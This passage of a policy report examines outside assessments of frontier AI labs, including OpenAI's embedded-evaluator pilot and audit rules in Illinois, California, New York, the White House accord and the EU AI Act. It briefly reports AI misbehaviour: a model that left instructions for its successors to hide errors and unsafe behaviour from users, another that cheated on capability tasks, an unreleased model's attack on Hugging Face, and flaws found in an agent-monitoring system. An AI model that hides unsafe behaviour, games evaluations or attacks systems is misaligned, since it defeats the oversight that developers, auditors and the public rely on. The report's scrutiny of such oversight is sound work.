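A second exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, came closer to that. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI accompanied them on site and lent them devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

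### The four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needed, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training).

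Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. OpenAI has divided this into four claims for Apollo to assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
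3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The first claim needs checking. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

Apollo can study the relevant code, data and training records and query checkpoints, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on the remaining claims.

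METR will look for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developers did not intend) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It may sample the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and will search for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments, with much more freedom than it had with gpt-oss. OpenAI chose the run, but choosing the largest left it little room to pick a flattering example. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed to a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, if they can settle its scope. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it free use of their models.

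Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, particularly how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited written reasoning. They will also see selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents, and can speak to researchers whom OpenAI has approved. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment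 and workspace.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use the company's own software to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work, and he is probably right. If Goodfire helps to correct a model, it can't also independently judge whether the correction worked. He also cited a report that Goodfire had turned down a possible $5bn takeover by OpenAI, which suggests it is at least not desperate for OpenAI's money.

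OpenAI's usual practice is to offer assessors payment, so Apollo and Goodfire may be working for a fee.

### What METR had asked for

In October METR published a three-part proposal for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. The first part, on alignment, covers how to analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. The second, on control, covers whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected. The third covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

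OpenAI agreed to some of this. METR wanted a broad survey of misalignment and got one training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The monitoring assessment would cover some of the second part if it goes ahead. None of the four agreements addresses the third part. METR had also written that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

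Anthropic, which made its pledge first, has allowed some work on the question that OpenAI's pilot leaves out. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. NPR reported that the assessment had raised concern about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and that some people in the field were calling for new regulation. A company is unlikely to commission such a report as advertising. But one report on one subject doesn't establish that evaluators at Anthropic have an employee's access, and OpenAI's pilot doesn't establish it for evaluators at OpenAI either.

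Critics said OpenAI's agreements were narrow compared with Altman's promise. Policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's scope extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging system employees use, and asked listeners to imagine being an "employee" without it.

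OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both statements may be true, but neither answers the complaint. Altman had set a standard by comparing the access to an employee's, and Transluce says its access "is not comparable", even though it has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

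The risk that an evaluator will take OpenAI's methods to a competitor may justify company laptops and confidentiality agreements. That risk is a weaker reason to withhold all internal messages, because OpenAI could have let evaluators search the messages about one training run under the same precautions.

### Who controls the text

Before the pilot, OpenAI had editorial control over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026. METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

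METR says in a footnote that it and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI's review would check only for confidential material. METR did not change its conclusions or soften its tone. But it told readers that OpenAI "would have had the legal right" to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned them not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

This right mattered because METR's own measurement was inconclusive. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted its cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. The higher figure is far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement,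 relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If METR had used those scores to reach the opposite conclusion, OpenAI could have stopped it from publishing. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has ever done this, but readers of a favourable report had only the informal understanding to rely on.

The terms have varied a good deal from one exercise to the next:

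| Exercise | OpenAI's control over the text | What evaluators could disclose about that control |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss review, 2025 | Approved METR's account | METR reported one reference that OpenAI asked it to remove |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approved METR's report | METR described OpenAI's right to block conclusions |
| Monitoring review, July–August 2026 | Could redact a broad public summary of a 61-page report | METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions |
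| Apollo, from the November 2026 agreements | May request redactions of confidential material | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce, from the November 2026 agreements | May request redactions and bars results on internal-only models | Transluce can disclose whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The pilot's terms are better than the summer's. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Transluce has editorial control of its report apart from the two restrictions in the table. But OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Readers would then have to trust Apollo's word, which gives some assurance but less than the evidence would.

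The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the more serious restriction. OpenAI had not released the model responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. If Transluce found another model like it, Transluce could not tell the public. Every new model is internal-only until its release, so Transluce also can't publish a warning about a model while OpenAI is deciding whether to release it.

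In the principles for outside assessors that it issued in September, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Computer security researchers commonly accept such a delay because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The delay is harder to defend when assessors find that a model is unsafe to release, since the company could release it before they publish.

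### Who may talk to the assessors

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless it can verify the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps unverified claims out of the report. But if an engineer said that the team had skipped a safety test and left no record of it, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it.

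Von Arx thought only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. But under Apollo's terms, if an unapproved employee approaches the assessors, the two sides can't have a substantive conversation until OpenAI has been informed.

If OpenAI chooses which employees the assessors interview, a problem can stay hidden even if nobody intends to hide it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 employees work on a model and five know about a serious fault. Assessors who interview ten employees at random have about a 42% chance of meeting at least one who knows. If OpenAI chooses the ten, the chance may be higher, because the company knows who works on what, or it may be zero. If all 100 can approach the assessors in confidence, the assessors can learn of the fault from any one of the five who comes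 forward. Confidentiality matters because employees with bad news about OpenAI are the least likely to come forward if they have to tell OpenAI first.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

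Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, with no details and nothing in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext.

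OpenAI said its investigation found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but did not describe the rest.

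On the public evidence, either account could be right. Companies often keep the details of a dismissal confidential, so OpenAI's not giving them doesn't prove it lacked grounds. But the former employees have made specific statements about what OpenAI told them, and the company has answered mostly in general terms.

The dismissals affect the pilot whichever account is true. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership on 8 October, the three warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak freely, and urged the company to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations. A list of approved interviewees might protect the people on it, who would know they had permission to talk, but the dismissals give everyone else a new reason to stay quiet.

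All three former employees regarded the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

### Disputes and conflicts of interest

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, and can approach the committee directly if the earlier steps fail. This is better than a procedure that ends with the chief executive, whose release decision may depend on the disputed finding. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's foundation, so Transluce's last appeal is still to part of the organisation it is assessing.

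OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are sensible checks. Its protocols for the pilot also cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period limits how soon someone who leaves one side can work for the other, or for a competitor. Such rules can protect the public from an assessor who hopes for a job at OpenAI, and can also protect OpenAI from one who plans to join Google.

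Mother Jones argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. Different terms are a problem because a company can learn which assessor accepts the least access and choose that one again. Some bargaining over access is unavoidable while the work is voluntary, because an assessor that refuses OpenAI's terms gets no access, though METR and Transluce would not lose a fee by refusing.

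### How much assurance the pilot can give

An academic paper published ten months earlier offers a scale for measuring such arrangements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors with deep access to confidential information should check AI companies' safety claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The authors include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, though the paper does not commit their employers. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

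- **AAL-1** was the best existing practice in January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's word. Auditors also look at risks across the company instead of at one system. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
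- **AAL-3** goes further in both respects, with auditors taking less for granted and examining more of the company's systems and procedures. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. This is also not yet feasible.

OpenAI's pilot falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR has access to checkpoints and training records, and Transluce to unedited reasoning, which is far more than evaluators get by sending questions to a finished model. The pilot is much further from AAL-2 in scope, because each organisation examines one part of OpenAI's technical work and nobody examines the company as a whole.

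Brundage and colleagues would give auditors governance records and information about how a company divides its computing power, as well as technical material and interviews. Auditors would also check whether the company follows its own safety policies. thezvi pointed out that none of the four assessments covers this. Auditors who checked it could ask what the Safety Advisory Group recommended before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and whether anyone overruled it.

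The pilot does follow some of the paper's other advice. Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee a complete, unredacted report, and Brundage and colleagues want boards to see full versions when the public can't. They also want findings to expire once the facts behind them change. That is a problem for a six-week study, whose findings could be out of date within months if OpenAI has a new model by then.

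### Whether an assessor could stop a release

None of the four organisations can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. OpenAI treats outside evaluations as a supplement to its own tests, and management still makes the final decision. An assessor could withdraw, publish a critical report within the agreed limits, or try to persuade the Safety and Security Committee. Persuading the committee is the most promising option because the committee can halt a release, but it has no duty to act on what Transluce reports.

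OpenAI has not asked any of the evaluators to weigh the benefits of a release either. All four assessments concern how models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice. Even if METR concluded that a training run had produced a dangerous model, OpenAI alone would decide whether its safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable.

The first phase doesn't require OpenAI to show assessors how it makes that decision. In a follow-up assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how it uses test results in release decisions, but the two organisations have not finalised the details.

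## Audits required by law or agreed with the White House

OpenAI negotiated the terms of its November pilot with the evaluators and could have refused any of them. It will have less choice from January 2028, when Illinois begins to require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315, on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the state House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

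### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500m in the previous calendar year. A start-up that passes the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold does not need an audit, though it must still publish some basic facts about each new model.

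The act covers only catastrophic risk, so it would not have applied to Bard's advice to scuba divers. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

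From 2028, each large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, and how it reviews those safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The company describes its own approach to each subject and sets the thresholds itself.

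The auditor checks whether the company has complied with all of this part of the act. The legislature set some of the standards for that check by deciding what companies must publish and barring them from making false statements about catastrophic risk. But it did not specify how much risk is too much. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, which cover how to conduct an audit. The auditor's only standard for whether a model is safe enough to release is the one the company wrote.

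The company chooses and pays the auditor. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety.

Auditors have a right to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published. The company may require them to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. As written, these terms give auditors better access than Apollo Research got from OpenAI, which may withhold material to protect its intellectual property.

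But the act gives the auditor a right to materials and does not mention interviews. It also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it does not include the auditor among those recipients. A cautious engineer would notice that omission after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied and describe any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry them out and given them enough power. This assessment could be the most useful part for outsiders, because SaferAI's researchers often couldn't tell from the frameworks who had a veto, and an auditor with access to a company's records probably could.

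Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company itself may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact that version too.

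### After a bad audit

The act does not allow the auditor or the state to block a release because of an audit's findings. The attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1m for a first violation and up to $3m for each later one. A company violates the act if it fails to comply with its own framework, so the auditor's report could become evidence in court, although a bad audit is not itself a violation.

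These are small sums. For the smallest company subject to the audit, $1m is 0.2% of a year's revenue. It would be 0.05% of the $2bn profit from the invented release at the start of this report. Companies probably worry more about embarrassment in front of customers and investors.

The act's closest equivalent to a licence is a disclosure statement that lists names, addresses, owners and contacts. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current statement on file. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

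Auditors will also often examine a decision long after customers have started using the model, because audits are annual and the leading companies release new models every few months. If the company has published the weights, it cannot recall them, however critical the audit is.

Under the Illinois act, a company can change its framework between audits without anyone's consent, even to lower a threshold for catastrophic risk. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is an improvement on Google's process before Bard, which allowed the company to relax its fairness standard in a private meeting.

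### California and New York

Illinois requires audits but describes a qualified auditor only in general terms. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that set detailed rules for auditors, but neither requires an AI company to hire one.

The main bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also have procedures for suspending them. A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the company must have no control over the auditor's conclusions. The law expressly does not require anyone to undergo an audit as a condition of developing or releasing an AI system.

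A company that volunteers for an audit gets little in return. If somebody sues it over harm, a court may treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive. An early draft of the bill would have given certified companies a defence against claims for injury or damage, and a later draft would have presumed that they had taken reasonable care. The legislature was probably right to drop both provisions, because they would have given companies a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, but dropping them also removed the strongest incentive to be audited.

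Another dropped provision would have done more to fill the gap in the Illinois law. An earlier version would have had a state commission write standards for auditors to apply to AI systems, including "advanced safety" standards above the legal minimum, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Auditors could then have measured a company against standards it had not written itself. Under the final law, the agency sets criteria for the auditors and holds working groups on standards, but it doesn't have to produce a safety standard for the models.

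The companion law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may check the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. They can't audit systems they helped to build, or assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the same company in the past 12 months. Licensed accountants can meet these requirements by following their own profession's rules.

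A registered auditor must also report what the audit left out and where the evidence or access fell short. With these details, a reader could tell a thorough evaluation from a rushed one, which is hard to do from only a statement that the evaluators found nothing. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its requirements largely match those of California's earlier frontier AI law, SB 53, and the Illinois act, which share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 requires an annual audit, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The RAISE Act therefore adds another set of disclosure duties without requiring an outsider to check what companies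 disclose.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the name reflects an executive order from the same day, in which Trump told the government to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows.

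The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team will check that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Finally, an independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

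The company decides what its controls are "intended" to do. If it intends a filter to catch half of all dangerous requests and it does, the control is operating as intended.

The board committee could be a bigger change. OpenAI was the only signatory that had scored above 25% for board oversight of risk in SaferAI's assessment of the companies' frameworks. It is harder for a chief executive to withhold information from a committee that hears directly from the outside auditor.

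The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), so none of these steps is legally enforceable. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn them into law as the technology develops. Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own if the federal rules require equivalent independent audits, but a voluntary accord is unlikely to qualify. A company that signed the accord and then hired no auditor might still face a claim like California's against OpenAI over misleading statements about safety.

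The accord has produced little so far. The companies agreed to meet and establish common standards. More than five weeks later, on 6 November, the chief executive of an auditing firm was still urging them to settle who may carry out the assessments, which suggests that they had not published any rules on this. Ten days after that, OpenAI announced a pilot of the sort of outside assessment the accord calls for. But Altman had promised to admit evaluators before the accord existed, so the accord probably had little to do with the pilot.

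### A clean audit of a bad release

Suppose a company's framework allows it to release a model if the model's filters block at least 90% of dangerous requests in a specified test and the chief executive approves. The filters block 92%, the chief executive approves, and the company publishes everything it should. The auditor repeats the test, gets the same score, finds the chief executive's signed approval and reports full compliance.

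Suppose that the requests that get through create a 2% chance of $400bn of harm, and that the release brings $5bn of benefits. As in the earlier worked example, society can expect a net loss of $3bn. The auditor has made no mistake, because its job was to check compliance with the framework, and the framework permitted this bad release.

A competitor has promised to block 95% on the same test and releases a similar model that blocks 94%. Its model is safer, but its auditor reports a deviation, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. Audits of this kind therefore give companies a reason to promise less or to avoid numbers altogether. If a framework requires only that the risk be "acceptable", as Google DeepMind's does, an auditor can confirm that the right people accepted it but would struggle to show that they were wrong.

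Judging whether a system should be released requires estimating the chance of harm, deciding how much is tolerable, and weighing it against the benefits. Illinois does not require the auditor to do any of this, or the company to consider benefits. The recommendations in the auditor's report are supposed to concern how the company can comply better. An auditor who thought a release reckless could perhaps say so in the report, but might hesitate because the company chooses the next year's auditor.

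### Why audits are still worth having

Companies do not always follow their own rules, and outsiders rarely find out. Hagey reports that Helen Toner learned what OpenAI's safety board had really approved only because she asked for proof, which auditors do routinely. An annual audit of that board would also have had a good chance of finding Microsoft's test in India.

In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley describes the Illinois act as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. That description is fair, and verification makes even a mediocre framework more valuable to the public. Critics who know that a company follows its published rules can concentrate on whether the rules are good enough. If the rules later improve, the auditors will already be in place.

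### Who would do the auditing

Some of the people calling for rules on auditors also sell audits. Avani Desai, who wrote the November appeal to the accord's signatories, runs Schellman, a firm that offers accredited AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she complains that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. BABL AI, another auditor, supported an earlier version of the California register, as Werner (2025) reports on the company's website in *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*. Both firms could gain if the rules kept out less qualified competitors. Desai's criticism is still right, since the accord's quoted terms set no such requirements.

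Auditor competence is a difficulty because the work needs two kinds of expertise. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to test internal controls and evidence, and that neither group can do every part of the job with its background alone. Under the Illinois act's wording, an accounting firm might qualify by contracting a few specialists. The act also doesn't specify how deeply the auditor must investigate, or refer to any scale such as the AI Assurance Levels.

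There may not be enough qualified people either. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will take 24 person-months and covers only one kind of danger. If an annual audit took the same effort and ten companies needed one, the work would occupy 20 specialists full time. An Illinois audit also has to cover weapons, cyberattacks and governance, so the real number could be several times higher. Many of the best candidates work for the companies they would be auditing. California's 12-month rule sensibly keeps recent employees away from their old projects, but it also shrinks the pool. The legislature was more lenient about auditors going to work for companies they had audited. An earlier draft barred them from taking such a job for a year after the audit, but the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

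Pay is the hardest problem for independence rules to solve. An auditor barred from charging fees that depend on the result can still hope to be hired again, and Illinois doesn't limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor. Even refusing fees doesn't completely remove an auditor's dependence on AI companies. METR takes no payment from them, but its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

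A public body could instead collect the money and assign the auditors, so that companies would have no say in who audits them. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the act, and it could have funded the audits the same way.

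## The European Union: the company decides and must justify itself

In the European Union, the company decides whether to release an AI model. It doesn't need permission, but it has to explain its decision to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Office can appoint its own experts to test the model and can tell the company to take it off the market.

The duties come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models (those that can do many tasks, like the models behind chatbots) apply to models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society could spread widely. The act's *Article 55*, as published by RGPD, requires the company to evaluate such a model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, to assess and mitigate the systemic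 risks, and to report serious incidents. The article does not set a level of risk above which a release is unacceptable.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the details, and its safety and security chapter covers release decisions. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups behind that chapter. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the Code.

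Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the act. Under Article 55, a company that has not signed, such as Meta, must still show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, but it has more freedom to choose how it justifies itself.

### How a company reaches its decision

A company that signs the safety chapter writes a safety framework covering at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, it must define measurable risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company explains which safeguards each tier requires, how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound.

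The company then adds a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something the model can do, users may get around its safeguards, and the model may improve after the tests. If the company still finds the risks acceptable, it may proceed. If not, it must hold the model back, restrict access or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

The company chooses the tiers and the size of the margin, and the Code requires only that both be "appropriate". The company must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it may express the result in words such as "moderate". It could therefore follow the Code without producing the numerical estimates that SaferAI found missing from every framework it studied.

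Benefits have no formal place in this decision. The chapter uses the act's definition of risk, the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and its criteria for accepting a risk do not mention anything that could offset it. Beneficial uses come up only in the introductory recitals, where signatories recognise the value of safeguards that reduce biological danger without unduly weakening a model's usefulness in medicine. This gives companies a reason to prefer some safeguards over others, but it doesn't justify accepting more risk.

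The European test is therefore closer to OpenAI's framework than to Google's AI principles. Under the Code, Anthropic has to show that the risk is acceptable by itself, so the benefits it weighs in its Risk Reports would not help it.

In practice, benefits could still influence where a company sets its tiers. A company that expects great medical value from a model might choose a more lenient threshold for biological risk and defend it as safe without mentioning medicine. Meta's old framework weighed benefits openly, so readers could at least see that benefits had affected the result.

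### What the AI Office receives, and when

The company first notifies the AI Office that its model probably has systemic risk. The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, and the Commission can also designate models itself. A company can argue that its model is an exception, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* shows. The company later submits its framework and the Model Report, which contains its reasons for going ahead.

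| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notification | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it |
| Framework | Within five business days of final internal approval, which must come no later than four weeks after notification and two weeks before release |
| Model Report | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of internal approval, and generally at least every six months for the company's most capable models |

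The AI Office should therefore have the framework at least a week before the release, and usually much earlier. But it may not see the company's justification for releasing the particular model until the day of release. A company can deliver the full Model Report late only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company must then promptly send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

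None of these steps requires the company to wait for a response from the AI Office. Even a company that sends its Model Report early can release the model before anyone there has read it.

In the report, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it made the decision. The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law prevents this, while the public gets at most a summary.

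The Code also requires companies to find the risks acceptable before they continue development, but a model that stays inside the company does not need a Model Report. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The most useful rule for such a case is probably the requirement that a signatory report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

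### When outsiders must test the model

The act lets a company evaluate its model through internal or independent outside testing, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). The Code requires both, with two exceptions.

One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment. The new model must not create materially different dangers or score higher on relevant benchmarks, except for minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so it usually can't use a competitor's carelessly built model to claim the exception. Flagship models should rarely qualify, because companies build them to outperform their predecessors.

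The other exception applies when a company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it makes its own decision. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so this exception could matter more than the drafters intended. A company that offered unattractive terms might also get no applicants, although it would have to justify its use of the exception in the Model Report.

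Evaluators must be financially independent of the company and free to reach their own conclusions. The Code also requires the company to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators cannot veto a release. The company must tell the AI Office whether and how their findings affected its decision, but it may conclude that the evaluators were wrong.

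### An invented model from training to challenge

On 1 March 2027 a hypothetical company, Alder, learns that its next training run will exceed 10²⁵ operations. It has until 15 March to notify the Commission. If it notifies the Commission that day, it must approve its framework by 12 April and give the AI Office access to it by 19 April. Alder can start from the example framework published by METR (2025), which is based mainly on the Code.

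Alder decides that a model reaches its upper biological tier when it solves 60% of a set of laboratory problems. To leave a safety margin of ten percentage points, Alder applies the tier's safeguards from 50%. The finished model scores 54%, so under Alder's framework its filters must block at least 95% of dangerous requests. Alder's staff measure 97%, but outside evaluators, given 20 business days, find requests the staff had missed and measure 93%. Alder improves the filters, measures 96% and accepts the remaining risk. It releases the model and submits the Model Report on 6 September.

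The AI Office might think 95% is too low, but neither the act nor the Code sets a threshold that Alder has failed to meet. To challenge the release, the AI Office would have to show that Alder's criteria were inappropriate or its assessment was faulty.

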